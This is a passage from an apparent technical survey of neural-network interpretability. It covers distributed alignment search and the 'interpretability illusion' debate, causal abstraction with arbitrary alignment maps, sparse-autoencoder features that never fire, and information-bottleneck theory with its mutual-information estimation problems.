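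They then looked for the effect in GPT-2 Small. The model had to complete sentences such as "After Mary and John reached the shop, John handed the milk to", where the right answer is "Mary". Earlier work had found that components in layers 7 and 8 signal the position of the repeated name, and that later components use this signal to pick the other name. The MLP in layer 8 contributes almost nothing. Makelov and colleagues nevertheless ran DAS on that MLP, and on the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output. They swapped activations between sentences that differed only in the order of the first two names, and measured how much the model's preference for the right name fell. A fall of 100% means the preference is gone, and a larger fall means it has reversed.

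| What they swapped | Fall in preference | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP layer | −8% | 0.0% |
| DAS direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Same direction, disconnected part removed | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| DAS direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Same direction, disconnected part removed | 127.5% | 63.1% |

Swapping the entire MLP layer slightly helps the model, while swapping one direction inside it removes almost half of the preference. Most of that effect disappears when the swap leaves out the part of the direction that the output matrix sends to zero. In the same test, the direction in the residual stream keeps nearly all of its effect, as one would expect of a genuine feature.

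The MLP result could also mean that the layer contains two subspaces that both carry the name position and normally cancel each other, and that the swap disturbs only one of them. Makelov and colleagues consider this implausible, because their results suggest that nearly every MLP between two communicating components would need such a pair.

Makelov and colleagues also connect the illusion to model editing. Earlier researchers had found that a small change to one weight matrix can alter a fact that a language model recalls, even when the matrix doesn't seem to store that fact. Makelov and colleagues show that swapping along one direction is approximately equivalent to such an edit. The edit could therefore work by activating a dormant pathway, so its success is weak evidence of where the fact was stored.

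### The reply

Wu and colleagues, who include several of the inventors of DAS, reject the word "illusion". Earlier layers determine the directions in which activations vary, and there is no reason for these to be perpendicular to the directions that later layers ignore. So a good feature will often have a disconnected part, and they regard this as ordinary in distributed representations.

They illustrate the point with the three-coordinate network. The third coordinate carries the signal, yet most of its direction, (0, 0, 1), lies in the subspace that doesn't affect the output. Removing that part leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2), and they calculate that a swap along the remainder has only 20% of the original effect. Makelov and colleagues' test would then reject the one genuine coordinate.

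The 20% figure depends on leaving the remainder at its reduced length, but the formula for swapping requires a direction of length one. With the remainder rescaled, (−1, 0, −1) becomes (−1, 0.8, −0.6), the output is 1.6 − 0.6 = +1, and the swap keeps its full effect. Wu and colleagues write in a footnote that rescaling would strengthen their objection, but rescaling removes the objection. The test still can't distinguish the two candidates, because the diagonal passes it too. The network has a single output number, so only one direction matters, and both candidates reduce to it. GPT-2's MLP has 768 outputs, so this coincidence is specific to the toy network. Makelov and colleagues concede that the labels "disconnected" and "dormant" are artificial in the toy network, since rotating the hidden layer exchanges the roles of the directions.

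The objections to the GPT-2 experiments are stronger. Only 4.2% of answers flipped, which Wu and colleagues take to mean that the experiment found nothing. The fall in preference can mislead, because a model whose confidence in the right name drops from 50.5% to 50.25% has lost about half of its preference without changing its behaviour. Makelov and colleagues prefer to measure the fall in preference because several components often share a signal, and three components with a 50% effect each would together flip the answer. Both points are fair, and they imply that the MLP direction has at most a partial effect. In a second experiment, on recalled facts, Makelov and colleagues trained and tested each direction on the same pair of facts. Wu and colleagues object that such a direction matches a trivial algorithm, "return the source's answer", and probably works for no other pair.

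The remaining dispute is partly about the purpose of the search. Someone looking for directions that can control the output has no reason to exclude the diagonal, but someone who wants to know what the network does on ordinary inputs should exclude it, because b is always 0 there. The criterion of causal relevance is normally meant to help explain what the network does on ordinary inputs, and for that purpose Makelov and colleagues' warning holds even if their GPT-2 example is weak.

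### Any network, any algorithm

DAS uses rotations, but the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require them. Sutter and colleagues asked what happens if the alignment map, the function that produces the new coordinates, can be any invertible function. They proved that every algorithm for a task is then an abstraction of every network that satisfies five assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as texts and digital images are.
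- No layer loses information, so different inputs always have different activations.
- At every layer, each possible answer has some activation vector that makes it the clear winner.
- The network is wide and deep enough to give each variable of the algorithm a coordinate in the right order, with at least one coordinate per layer to spare.
- The network solves the task.

The theorem covers interventions whose values come from actual inputs, which are the ones that researchers perform in practice.

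The coloured shapes show why it holds. The network that represents a picture as (s, c) answers "square" if the first coordinate is positive. A more roundabout algorithm first computes whether shape and colour agree, a = s·c, and then outputs a·c. Since c·c = 1, this output always equals s, so the algorithm is correct even though the network never computes a.

We can number the pictures: red square 1, blue square 2, red circle 3, blue circle 4. We can then choose an alignment map that sends them to (1, 1), (2, 2), (3, 3) and (4, 4). The first new coordinate can stand for a, because it identifies the picture and the picture determines a. Replacing a red square's first coordinate with a blue square's gives (2, 1). The algorithm now has a = −1 and c = +1, so it answers "circle".

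No picture has the new coordinates (2, 1), so the alignment map can still send them back to any unused activation vector. If that vector has a negative first coordinate, as (−5, 7) does, the network outputs "circle" too. Each of the twelve mixed pairs of this kind can be given an unused vector whose first coordinate has the right sign. Interchange-intervention accuracy is then perfect for an algorithm that the network doesn't run.

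The general proof repeats this construction at each layer. A countable set of inputs produces only countably many mixed combinations, while uncountably many activation vectors lead to each answer, so there is always an unused vector for each combination. The algorithm's computation takes place entirely in the alignment map. Sutter and colleagues call this an extreme form of overfitting, and they stress that the theorem doesn't show that such a map could be learned from limited data.

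Their experiments show that training can get surprisingly close. They used reversible neural networks, which are invertible by design, as flexible maps. On the equality task, rotations work well in the early layers of a small trained network and much worse in the third, which would normally suggest that the variables are easier to find early on. The flexible maps remove this difference and also exceed 80% accuracy on a network with random weights. However, an algorithm that copies the first input vector stayed near 50% with every kind of map.

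Sutter and colleagues found a more dramatic result in language models. They tested Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters on completing a sentence with the right name. With a flexible map, alignment was 100% for randomly initialised models of every size, although these models can't do the task and so don't satisfy the theorem's last assumption. The two smallest models never learn the task, and their alignment was worse after training than before.

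The 410-million-parameter model starts to learn the task at around training step 3,000. An eight-layer alignment map is nearly perfect throughout training, including at the start. Maps with one or two layers become perfect only as training goes on, and a linear map comes close only for the fully trained model, roughly in step with the model's accuracy. Training seems to make the relevant information easier to reach, but the eight-layer map's results don't show this because it succeeds from the start.

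### Which alignment maps to allow

Requiring the map to be linear is the obvious restriction, and the Pythia curves make it seem reasonable. Sutter and colleagues are inclined to agree but say they can't give a formal reason. The linear map sometimes scores higher than the model's own accuracy, so it too may be learning part of the task. They also cite evidence that some networks store information non-linearly. A linear search would miss such features, so its failure would be weak evidence that the network lacks them.

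One can instead limit the complexity of the map, or report accuracy at several levels of complexity. Researchers had the same debate about probes, because a sufficiently complex probe can memorise the answers. They proposed control tasks, complexity penalties and measures of description length, but never settled on one. There's no obvious reason why the choice should be easier here. But the map's accuracy on the same network with random weights is at least a useful baseline. If the map is equally accurate there, its accuracy on the trained network is not evidence of anything that training produced.

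The most promising restriction is to require the map to generalise. When Sutter and colleagues trained the map on one set of names and tested it on another, the accuracy was low. A map that has found where the model stores the order of the names shouldn't depend on which names are used. Testing on ordinary held-out data isn't strict enough, since the flexible maps passed that test even on random networks. The test inputs must differ from the training inputs in some respect that the proposed algorithm ignores.

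Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger (2026), in *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?*, assume a correct constructive abstraction, with one block of coordinates for each concept, and ask how much the representation can change before the abstraction breaks. Their theorem shows that the changes that preserve every abstraction built on the blocks are invertible changes within each block, followed by a reordering of the coordinates, provided that the assignment of coordinates to concepts is reordered in the same way.

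Their counterexample, rewritten for the coloured shapes, replaces (s, c) with (s·c, c). This loses no information, but setting the shape to square now means copying the colour into the first coordinate instead of setting it to a fixed value, and reading the shape requires both coordinates. A change that mixes blocks may still preserve one particular abstraction, but it always breaks at least one.

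This explains when an edit to a whole block has the same meaning in two representations, and why edits to single coordinates within a block may not. It doesn't help us find the blocks. Zaghw and colleagues transferred edits from one small autoencoder to others in an experiment on synthetic data, and the results stayed close to the intended ones. They had labels for the concepts and an architecture that matched the process that generated the data, and they used a rule that excluded six of the ten recipient models for poor reconstruction.

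Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, treat alignment with an algorithm as necessary but not sufficient, and test whether two models share an algorithm without specifying what the algorithm is. They create variants of each model by changing components that don't affect its task behaviour, then check whether the representations of one model's variants can be distinguished from the other model's. On the name-completion task, the average score was 0.73 within the GPT-2 family, 0.92 within the Pythia family and 0.13 between the two, which agrees with earlier studies of how each family does the task. To use the method, someone must first identify the irrelevant components, which requires a causal claim about the model.

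### Dictionary features that never fire

For SAE features, a simpler question about use is whether a dictionary entry ever fires. Researchers often count a known feature as recovered if its direction closely matches an entry's decoder direction, for example with a cosine similarity of at least 0.90, where 1 means parallel. That comparison ignores the encoder, so it doesn't test whether the entry fires. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (Bal, 2026) tested how much this omission matters.

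Bal trained a toy model to compress 32 sparse features into 8 dimensions. It represented 22 well and dropped the other 10. Bal then trained SAEs with 128 dictionary entries on the model's activations. An average input contains fewer than two active features, but a good SAE could use 4 entries at a time, and a deliberately degraded one could use 13. For each of the 22 features, Bal took the dictionary entry with the closest decoder direction, presented inputs that contained only that feature, and ablated the entry. Bal measured how much the feature's output fell relative to the average change in all other outputs.

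In the good SAE, the median ratio was about 169, so most matches were real. But 2 of the 22 matched entries never fired in 500 samples, although their directions matched almost perfectly. In the degraded SAE, 17 of 22 never fired. Ablating an entry that is already zero can't change anything, so Bal calls these features causally inert.

The abstract overstates the result by presenting the 17 as 77% of the features that pass the 0.90 bar. They are 77% of all nearest matches, including those that fail the bar, and Bal names only one of the 17 as passing. When Bal repeated the experiment with fully deterministic training, 18 features in the degraded SAE passed, and 3 of those were inert. In the good SAE, all 22 passed and 2 were inert. The rate among well-matched features is therefore closer to 10 or 20% than to 77%, though each figure comes from a single training run.

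All five inert features in the repeat were inert for the same reason. The toy model had stored pairs of features in opposite directions along one line. For example, feature P might point right and feature Q left, while the SAE has learned a single dictionary entry pointing right. When P is active, the encoder computes a positive number and the entry fires, but when Q is active, the number is negative and the encoder replaces it with zero. The cosine score ignores the sign, so both features count as recovered.

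This is also how a feature can be steerable without ever firing. If an experimenter forces the entry's coefficient to −1, which the encoder would never produce, the decoder outputs an arrow pointing left, and feature Q appears in the output. In one of Bal's pairs, the shared entry fired on every sample of one feature and on none of the second, yet forcing it negative raised the second feature 310 times as much as the average of the rest. The entry would therefore work for steering the second feature but not for monitoring it.

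Better training doesn't solve the problem, since a better SAE matches the shared line even more exactly. Keeping the sign of the match reveals the problem. In the degraded SAE, entries can also stay inactive because other entries fill the limited number of active places. Only a check of when entries fire will detect this, and it requires only one pass through the encoder.

Bal's test on a real model was very small. It used one published SAE for one layer of GPT-2 Small and 83 handwritten concepts, each with eight sentences that contained it and eight that didn't. The true directions are unknown in a real model, so Bal estimated them from the average difference between the two sets and lowered the threshold for a match to 0.5. Only 7 concepts met it, and 1 of the 7 matched entries never fired. With so few matches, the true share of matched entries that never fire could plausibly be anywhere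 from under 1% to over 50%.

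## Minimal sufficient information

An intervention shows whether a feature affects the output, but not whether the representation also stores information the task doesn't need, such as the colour in the pair (s, c). Minimality measures the amount of this unneeded information in bits.

### Sufficient and minimal

Achille and Soatto (2017), in *Emergence of Invariance and Disentanglement in Deep Representations*, call a representation Z sufficient for the label Y if the input X tells us nothing more about Y once we know Z. In terms of mutual information:

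I(Z;Y) = I(X;Y)

By the data processing inequality, no representation Z computed from X can carry more information about Y than X does. A sufficient representation is minimal if I(Z;X) is as small as sufficiency allows. Achille and Soatto measure this size in bits, not dimensions, so a layer with thousands of coordinates can hold less information about X than a layer with ten.

| Representation | Bits about the picture, I(Z;X) | Bits about the label, I(Z;Y) | Sufficient? | Minimal? |
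|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape alone | 1 | 1 | yes | yes |
| Colour alone | 1 | 0.531 | no | no |
| Both (s, c) | 1.469 | 1 | yes | no |
| Mixture (2s+c, s+2c) | 1.469 | 1 | yes | no |

Shape holds 1 bit, and colour adds only 0.469 because it is already 90% predictable from shape, so together they hold 1.469 bits. Colour alone is as compact as shape but isn't sufficient. The mixture has the same values as the pair, so a minimality score can't distinguish them. Wang and Jordan's probability of necessity also penalises the superfluous colour, but based on whether changing the colour would change the label.

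With noisy labels, a minimal sufficient representation can hold more bits about the input than the input holds about the label. If the label matches the shape in 75% of cases, the picture gives 0.189 bits about the label. But the probability of each label depends on the shape, so a sufficient representation has to keep the full 1 bit that identifies the shape.

### The information bottleneck

The usual theory of lossy compression starts from a distortion function, which specifies how bad each kind of error is. Tishby, Pereira and Bialek (1999), in *The information bottleneck method*, objected that choosing this function already amounts to choosing the important features. Nobody knows the correct distortion function for speech, for example, but one may well have a transcript. They therefore let a second variable Y define what matters, and looked for the Z that minimises

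I(Z;X) − β I(Z;Y)

At β = 0 the best Z is a constant. As β grows, Z keeps more and more detail. The optimal encoder assigns an input x to a code z with probability

P(z | x) = P(z) / A(x) × exp(−β D[P(Y | x) ‖ P(Y | z)])

where A(x) makes the probabilities add up to one. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero if two distributions agree and grows as the second becomes a worse prediction of the first. A red square and a blue square have the same label odds, so they have the same chance of landing in each code, and the colour disappears. P(z) and P(Y | z) themselves depend on the assignment, so the algorithm starts from a guess, updates the assignment, recomputes each code's label odds, and repeats.

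For a label Y with a few classes, the list of probabilities P(Y | X) is always a minimal sufficient statistic. But if every picture X has slightly different probabilities, the list identifies the picture and compresses nothing. Useful compression then requires losing a little information about the label, which is a reason to accept a trade-off instead of insisting on sufficiency. *Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (2022) gives the usual reason, that exact minimal sufficient statistics exist only for special distributions, but this seems too strong for labels with a few classes.

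### When the picture determines the label

Kolchinsky, Tracey and Van Kuyk (2018), in *Caveats for information bottleneck in deterministic scenarios*, showed that the objective behaves badly when the label is a deterministic function of the input, as it is for the coloured shapes. They put β on the other term and maximise

I(Z;Y) − β I(Z;X), with β between 0 and 1

Shape scores 1 − β, the pair 1 − 1.469β, colour 0.531 − β, and a constant 0, so shape scores highest for every β strictly between 0 and 1. The same holds in general: I(Z;X) is at least I(Z;Y), so no score can exceed (1 − β)H(Y), and a copy of the label always reaches that limit. At β = 0, which corresponds roughly to ordinary training, all sufficient representations tie. At β = 1, the constant, the copy of the label and everything on the curve between them tie. Adjusting β therefore doesn't control the amount of compression. As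 Kolchinsky and colleagues point out, this helps someone who only wants the minimal sufficient representation, because almost any β will produce it.

A more awkward result is that an optimal representation can be just an unreliable copy of the label. Suppose Z reports the label with probability α and otherwise outputs a blank. It then carries α bits about the label and α bits about the picture, which is the best ratio possible. With α = 0.531, Z is as informative about the label as colour is, but scores better because it carries about half as much information about the picture. With α = 1, Z is sufficient and minimal, so a minimal sufficient representation may contain only the label. In ImageNet, the objective does not favour moderate compression that groups border collies with golden retrievers over compression that groups them with teapots.

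Kolchinsky and colleagues restored β's control over compression by squaring the penalty, which gives I(Z;Y) − β I(Z;X)². For the coloured shapes, any positive β up to 0.5 now yields the full bit, and β = 1 yields half a bit. They tried both objectives on the handwritten digits in MNIST. The original objective produced only three kinds of solution: no compression, one tight cluster per digit, and all digits in a single cluster. The squared one produced 10, 6, 3 and then 1 cluster as β increased. But the clusters made little sense. One run separated the 1s and the 7s and grouped the other eight digits together, and other runs with the same β grouped the digits differently.

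These problems affect most classification tasks. Each training picture usually occurs once, with one label, so the label is a function of the picture in the training data even if annotators would sometimes disagree. A small amount of label noise changes the results only slightly. If a multilayer classifier makes no errors, every layer must carry all H(Y) bits about the label, so every layer is sufficient, though some may hold more surplus information than others.

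### Nuisances disappear, correlates don't

Why should anyone want a minimal representation, apart from saving space? Achille and Soatto's answer is that it ignores nuisances. They define a nuisance N as a variable that affects the input but is independent of the label, so that I(N;Y) = 0. For a sufficient representation they prove that

I(Z;N) ≤ I(Z;X) − I(X;Y)

The right-hand side is the surplus, the bits that Z holds about the input beyond those that the input holds about the label. The proof has four steps:

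1. Y and N affect Z only through X, so Z cannot carry more information about the two of them than about X: I(Z;Y,N) ≤ I(Z;X).
2. The left-hand side splits into I(Z;N) + I(Z;Y | N).
3. Since N is independent of Y, knowing N doesn't reduce the initial uncertainty about Y, though it may reduce the uncertainty that remains after seeing Z. So I(Z;Y | N) ≥ I(Z;Y).
4. Sufficiency allows us to replace I(Z;Y) by I(X;Y), and rearranging gives the result.

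They also show that some nuisance always comes within H(Y | X) of this limit, and reaches it if the input determines the label. In that case, a sufficient representation is as insensitive to nuisances as possible exactly when it is minimal.

The pair (s, c) has a surplus of 0.469 bits. The nuisance that accounts for it is whether the colour agrees with the shape, a = s·c, rather than colour itself. Colour and shape agree in 90% of squares and 90% of circles, so a is independent of the label. The entropy of a is 0.469 bits, and the pair determines a completely. Shape alone has no surplus and contains no information about a.

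Colour itself is not a nuisance in this sense, because it shares 0.531 bits with the label. If we put colour in place of N, step 3 fails, because once we know the colour, shape gives only 0.469 further bits about the label instead of 1. Shape is the ideal representation for this task, but it still carries 0.531 bits about colour, and a probe can guess the colour from it with 90% accuracy. The same problem affects every sufficient representation, since anything that reveals the shape also helps to predict the colour. An audit that required no information about colour would therefore reject even the ideal representation. Minimality removes only the part of the colour that the shape doesn't predict.

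This premise is easy to overlook, because people also use "nuisance" for things like the grass behind the dogs. Achille and Soatto hope that invariance will stop a classifier from overfitting to spurious correlations between nuisances and labels in the training data. Their theorem supports this if the correlation arises by chance in a small sample and N is independent of the label in the wider population. It doesn't support this if the correlation holds throughout the collection, because if shape and colour always agreed, colour alone would also be sufficient and minimal.

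Achille and Soatto reject an alternative definition of a nuisance as a variable that adds nothing about the label once we have seen the picture. This definition is too weak because, whenever the picture determines the label, every variable would count as a nuisance, including the shape.

One illustration of the theory uses a network trained to recognise 40 attributes in the CelebA photographs. A second network then reconstructed each face from the first network's representation. When the information in the first network's weights was restricted more tightly, the reconstructions kept the facial features, but the backgrounds and hairstyles became more random. The backgrounds are a convincing example of a network discarding information its task doesn't need, but the hairstyles are less convincing because several of the 40 attributes describe hair.

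### Minimal for which task?

Information that is surplus for one task may be essential for another. For example, contrastive learning trains an encoder without labels by making two altered copies of each picture and rewarding representations that match for copies of the same picture and differ for copies of different ones. The second copy plays the role of Y. Suppose the alterations recolour the objects at random. The copies then share the shape but not the colour, so the minimal sufficient representation keeps only the shape. Someone who later uses it to sort the original pictures by colour has 0.531 bits of information about colour instead of 1, and misclassifies one picture in ten. They would make no mistakes if the encoder had also kept the colour.

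*To Compress or Not to Compress* (2023), a review of self-supervised learning, describes the bottleneck as extracting only the information in X that is relevant to Y. Without labels, Y is unspecified, and whoever chooses the alterations decides what is relevant. Bengio, Courville and Vincent advise discarding as little information as is practical, which is sensible when the later tasks are unknown.

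Minimality is always relative to a stated label, as Tishby and colleagues pointed out in their original paper. For the same recording, the label is the transcript if the goal is to recognise speech and the speaker's identity if the goal is to recognise the speaker.

This answers the objection, but it limits where the criterion is useful. In Achille and Soatto's example, a controller that decides whether to steer a vehicle to the right doesn't need to model how surfaces reflect light, so it should clearly discard that information. But a language model may have to continue any text, and almost anything in the input could matter for some continuation, so minimality could exclude little. To apply the criterion to such a model, one has to pick a narrow task first, and a representation that fails the criterion for that task may be what the model needs for its other tasks.

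### Counting bits in a deterministic network

We can count the bits by hand for the coloured shapes, but in real networks the count is usually uninformative. *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues, 2018) explains why. Most networks are deterministic, and with a strictly increasing activation function such as tanh, different inputs almost always produce different activations. I(Z;X) then equals the entropy of the inputs if they come from a finite dataset, whatever the network has learned, and is infinite if they are continuous.

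Suppose a network shrinks the colour coordinate until it represents a picture as (s, 0.001c). The representation still holds 1.469 bits, because a perfect observer can tell 0.001 from −0.001, although for most purposes the colour has gone. If we round the coordinates to one decimal place, it holds 1 bit. The amount of information therefore depends on how precisely we read the activations, and the definition of mutual information doesn't specify a precision.

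### The dispute over a compression phase

This problem was central to a long argument. In *Opening the Black Box of Deep Neural Networks via Information*, Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017) reported that training has two phases. The layers gain information about the label in a short fitting phase, then slowly lose information about the input in a much longer compression phase. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby trained a network with at most 12 units per layer to sort 12-bit inputs into two classes. They estimated the information by binning, or rounding each activation to one of a limited number of values. They argued that compression helps explain why deep networks do well on new data.

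Saxe and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2018 with ReLU activations, which are zero for negative inputs and grow without limit for positive ones. According to *A Generalized Information Bottleneck Theory of Deep Learning* (Westphal, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025), only the tanh networks compressed, although the ReLU networks also generalised well. The exchange became heated, and the response to Saxe and colleagues included the sentence "The authors don't know how to estimate mutual information correctly", according to *Information Bottleneck* (2021), a study of networks whose activations take only finitely many values.

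Goldfeld and colleagues concluded that both sides had been measuring something other than I(Z;X). In a deterministic tanh network, I(Z;X) is constant or infinite, so it cannot fall during training. Binning instead measures clustering, because the activations occupy fewer bins when those of similar inputs move close together.

To study the effect properly, they added Gaussian noise to every hidden unit, which makes I(Z;X) finite and dependent on the weights. Their simplest example is a single tanh neuron with four possible input values, where −3, −1 and 1 belong to one class and 3 to the other. As training increases the neuron's weight, the four outputs first spread out, and then the first three cluster near −1, the lower limit of tanh. If the inputs are equally common, the output carries 2 bits of information when all four values are distinguishable, and 0.81 bits once those three are indistinguishable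 from one another.

They found the same rise and fall in a noisy version of Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby's network, and the fall coincided with the formation of clusters. The link between compression and generalisation looked doubtful, because the tanh network's test loss began to rise at around epoch 3,200 while two of its layers were still compressing. A version with constrained weights barely compressed and was slightly more accurate, at 98% against 97%. This is only one pair of small networks, but it shows that good generalisation doesn't require compression.

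The activation function doesn't fully explain compression either. A purely linear network in Goldfeld and colleagues' experiments also compressed. *Adaptive Estimators Show Information Compression in Deep Neural Networks* (2019) used a different estimator and found compression with three activation functions that don't level off for large inputs as tanh does. ReLU networks compressed in some runs, but the average over 50 starting points showed no distinct phases.

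Westphal and colleagues recover a compression phase for five activation functions, including ReLU, by replacing the usual complexity term with one based on synergy, the information that inputs provide only in combination. However, they still estimate it by binning, and showing that the new quantity falls during training doesn't show that the original one does too. Spiridonov, Rahmansetayesh and Baldi (2026), in *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks*, cite a meta-analysis which found that the choice of estimator profoundly affected the results. The compression phase has not held up as a general claim about how networks learn. Representations do cluster by class, but this can be measured without estimating information.

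### What a finite sample can guarantee

Even when mutual information is finite, one has to estimate it from a sample. McAllester and Stratos (2018), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, consider any method that takes N samples and returns a lower bound on the mutual information. They require the bound to be valid with 99% probability for every possible distribution. For N of at least 50, they prove that such a method will, with at least 96% probability, return no more than

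2 ln N + 5

The unit is the nat, which is about 1.44 bits. With a million samples, the limit is 47 bits. Certifying 100 bits would take about 90 trillion samples.

The argument is a version of the birthday paradox. Suppose we draw N pictures and they are all different. They may come from an endless supply or from a stock of a few times N² pictures, where a repeat would still be unlikely. A valid lower bound has to allow for the smaller stock, whose entropy is only about 2 ln N, and mutual information can't exceed entropy. McAllester and Stratos also found an error in the proof that MINE, a popular neural estimator, needs far fewer samples.

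How much does this matter for the two criteria? Sufficiency is hardly affected. It requires a lower bound on I(Z;Y), and a label with 1,000 classes has at most 10 bits of entropy. To show that a representation is minimal, one needs an upper bound on I(Z;X), which the theorem doesn't address. If the encoder adds noise of a known kind, such a bound is available, because

I(Z;X) ≤ average over x of D[P(Z | x) ‖ Q(Z)]

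for any distribution Q that we care to choose. A poor choice of Q makes the bound loose, so the representation may look less minimal than it is. The theorem matters most to someone who wants to prove that a representation retains a great deal about its input.

The theorem also covers only guarantees that hold for every distribution. McAllester and Stratos themselves suggest estimating two entropies separately and subtracting one from the other. The result is neither an upper nor a lower bound, but in their tests it gave realistic values for large amounts of information. Other methods make assumptions about the data.

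### Adding noise

The noise that Goldfeld and colleagues add makes the quantity well defined, and a moderate amount has little effect on accuracy. On MNIST, a network without noise and one with a noise level of 0.05 each made 50 errors. The number of errors rose to 86 at a noise level of 0.2 and to about 2,200 at 0.5.

The number of samples required is a bigger problem. To estimate I(Z;X) in the small 12-input network to within about 0.8 nats, their theorem requires 4 billion samples, though in practice the estimates were stable from 4 million. The number grows exponentially with layer width, so the method is impractical for layers with hundreds of units. Binning also fails for layers that wide. In their MNIST network, even two bins per unit were enough to tell nearly all 10,000 images apart, and the estimate stayed almost constant throughout training.

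Whether a given training run shows compression also depends on the noise level. In the example with one neuron, a higher noise level makes the three similar inputs indistinguishable from the start, so the information only rises as the two classes separate. It's reasonable to use the noise that the network had during training, since the network had to work with it. Noise added afterwards is an arbitrary choice of precision, like the width of a bin.

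### Usable information

Another option is to count only the information that a given kind of predictor can use. Xu and colleagues called this V-information in 2020, where V is the permitted class of predictors:

I_V(Z → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | Z)

H_V(Y) is the lowest average log loss that a predictor in V can achieve without seeing Z, and H_V(Y | Z) is the lowest it can achieve with Z. If V contains every possible predictor, the difference H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | Z) is the ordinary mutual information between Y and Z.

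In the coloured-shapes example, the pair (s, c) holds all 0.469 bits about whether shape and colour agree, but a linear predictor with a logistic output can use none of them, because agreement depends on the product of the two coordinates. If a later layer computes and stores the product, the usable information rises from 0 to 0.469 bits, whereas such processing can never increase ordinary mutual information. *Learning Optimal Representations with the Decodable Information Bottleneck* (2020) builds on the idea that only decodable information should count. Seddik and Fard take a related approach, using cross-entropy stand-ins for minimality in latent reasoning.

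Spiridonov and colleagues used such a measure on nine image networks trained on ImageNet. For each convolutional layer, they trained a decoder to reconstruct small patches of the layer's input from the layer's output for those patches. Recoverability is the share of the patches' variance that the decoder reproduces on held-out data. They used one patch from each of 40,000 training and 8,000 validation images, far fewer than the millions of samples above. Other sample sizes changed the results by about 0.01 at most.

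In seven of the nine networks, recoverability fell from close to 1.0 at the start to 0.1–0.4 by the final layer, counting only layers whose filters cover more than one pixel. How severely a layer squeezes its input predicted recoverability more consistently than depth did. Trained layers were sometimes more recoverable than layers with random weights and sometimes less, which is further evidence that training has no general tendency to compress.

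The measure has two weaknesses as a test of minimality. It compares a layer with its own input, not with the original picture. It also depends on the decoder, since wider decoders kept recovering more information from layers with a real bottleneck. As with any probe, a high score shows that surplus information remains, but a low score may mean either that it is gone or that the decoder is too weak to recover it.

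### Description length

Description length also accounts for how hard the predictor is to learn. Suppose a sender transmits 1,000 labels to someone who already has the representations, encoding each label with a predictor trained on the labels sent so far. A label takes almost no bits when the prediction is confident and correct. The number of bits per label soon approaches zero if the representation is shape, but never falls below 0.469 on average if it is colour. If a representation is sufficient but so complicated that the label is hard to learn from it, many labels are sent at a higher number of bits before the predictor becomes accurate. Description length is therefore a good measure of how accessible the label is, but it doesn't penalise surplus information that is easy to ignore.

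Achille and Soatto apply a related idea to the network's weights, asking how much information about the dataset training stores in them. When they gave random labels to CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, the information needed to fit the labels grew in proportion to the number of examples, but it levelled off with the real labels. This measures memorisation of the dataset rather than what Z retains about a new picture. They prove a link between the two, but the tight version assumes that the noise on the weights is of a particular kind and that the components of the input are uncorrelated. The second assumption fails for photographs, where neighbouring pixels are strongly correlated.

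### Newer estimators

Some recent methods estimate the best possible trade-off or replace I(Z;X). *Neural Estimation of the Information Bottleneck Based on a Mapping Approach* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2025) rewrites the bottleneck problem so that a neural network learns only one unknown function. On two small problems, its estimates approached the true curve as the sample size rose from 32 to 128. On MNIST, its points almost coincided with the curve that Kolchinsky and colleagues had derived, and clustered near the corner where Z is a copy of the label. An older variational method matched the curve only roughly. Such estimates show what the best encoder for a dataset could achieve, but not how close a particular network comes to it.

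*Implicit Hypothesis Testing and Divergence Preservation in Neural Network Representations* (Aksoy, Bhattacharjee and Jung, 2026) tracks the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the representations of different classes, estimated from the distances between neighbouring samples. This is closer to sufficiency than to minimality, since it measures the evidence about the label that a representation retains. The divergence can also be infinite, as it is for the ideal representation of the coloured shapes, because squares and circles never have the same shape coordinate.

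Traditional estimators of mutual information often fail beyond about 10 dimensions, because the number of samples they need grows exponentially. *Accurate Estimation of Mutual Information in High Dimensional Data* (Abdelaleem, Martini and Nemenman, 2025) is the most useful advance for ordinary estimation. It shows that neural estimators can avoid this problem if a few hidden dimensions account for the dependence between two variables, however many dimensions the data have. The neural estimators were reliable with as few as 256 samples of 500-dimensional synthetic data, and also gave good results on noisy MNIST images with 784 dimensions and CIFAR images with 3,072.

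Unlike most others, this procedure checks its estimate by repeating it on smaller subsets of the data. If the values drift with the sample size, it corrects the bias or flags the estimate as unreliable. It also reports confidence intervals. InfoNCE estimates, which are common in contrastive learning, still can't exceed the logarithm of the batch size, or 7 bits for batches of 128.

None of this contradicts McAllester and Stratos, because it depends on assuming a simple hidden structure. That assumption is plausible for the information a representation shares with a label or with a single factor such as colour, but much less plausible for the information a wide layer shares with its whole input. If the layer is deterministic, there is still no meaningful number to estimate.

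## Separability: what it means to keep factors apart

A representation that stores shape and colour as the pair (s, c) carries the same information as one that stores the mixture (2s+c, s+2c), so we can't distinguish them by counting bits. Yet most people would say that only the first keeps shape and colour apart. The difference is hard to define exactly, partly because researchers use "separable" for at least three properties.

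In its weakest sense, separability means that inputs with different contents get different representations. Seddik and Fard use the word in roughly this sense when they ask for a margin between the vectors of different latent thoughts. The pair and the mixture both meet this condition, since each gives the four kinds of picture four different values. Colour alone does not, because red squares and red circles get the same value.

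A stronger requirement is that a linear reader, meaning a weighted sum with a threshold, can distinguish the contents. The mixture also passes this test, since twice its first coordinate minus its second equals 3s. The recoding (s·c, c), whose first coordinate records whether shape and colour agree, fails. Its squares lie at (1, 1) and (−1, −1) and its circles at (−1, 1) and (1, −1), so no straight line separates the squares from the circles.

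The strongest sense of separability is disentanglement, in which each factor has its own coordinate. Only the pair does this. The difference matters little for reading the factors, but a lot for editing coordinates one at a time. In the mixture, a red circle is (−1, 1), and a red square has a first coordinate of 3. Changing only the circle's first coordinate to 3 gives (3, 1), which decodes to a shape of 5/3 and a colour of −1/3, an exaggerated square that is slightly blue.

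### Three definitions that disagree

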